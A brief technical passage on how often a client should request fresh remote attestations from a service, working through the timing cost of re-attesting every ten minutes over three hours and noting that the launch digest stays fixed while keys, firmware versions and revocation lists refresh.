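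How often a client should request a new attestation depends on how long it stays connected. A message summary takes seconds, so a new attestation for each connection leaves little time for the system to change before the session ends. A client that needs the service for three hours could reconnect every ten minutes, and the 18 attestations, at 1.2 seconds each, would take about 22 seconds in total. Each would provide a new key, current firmware versions and the latest revocation list the host had delivered, but the launch digest would still date from 09:00.
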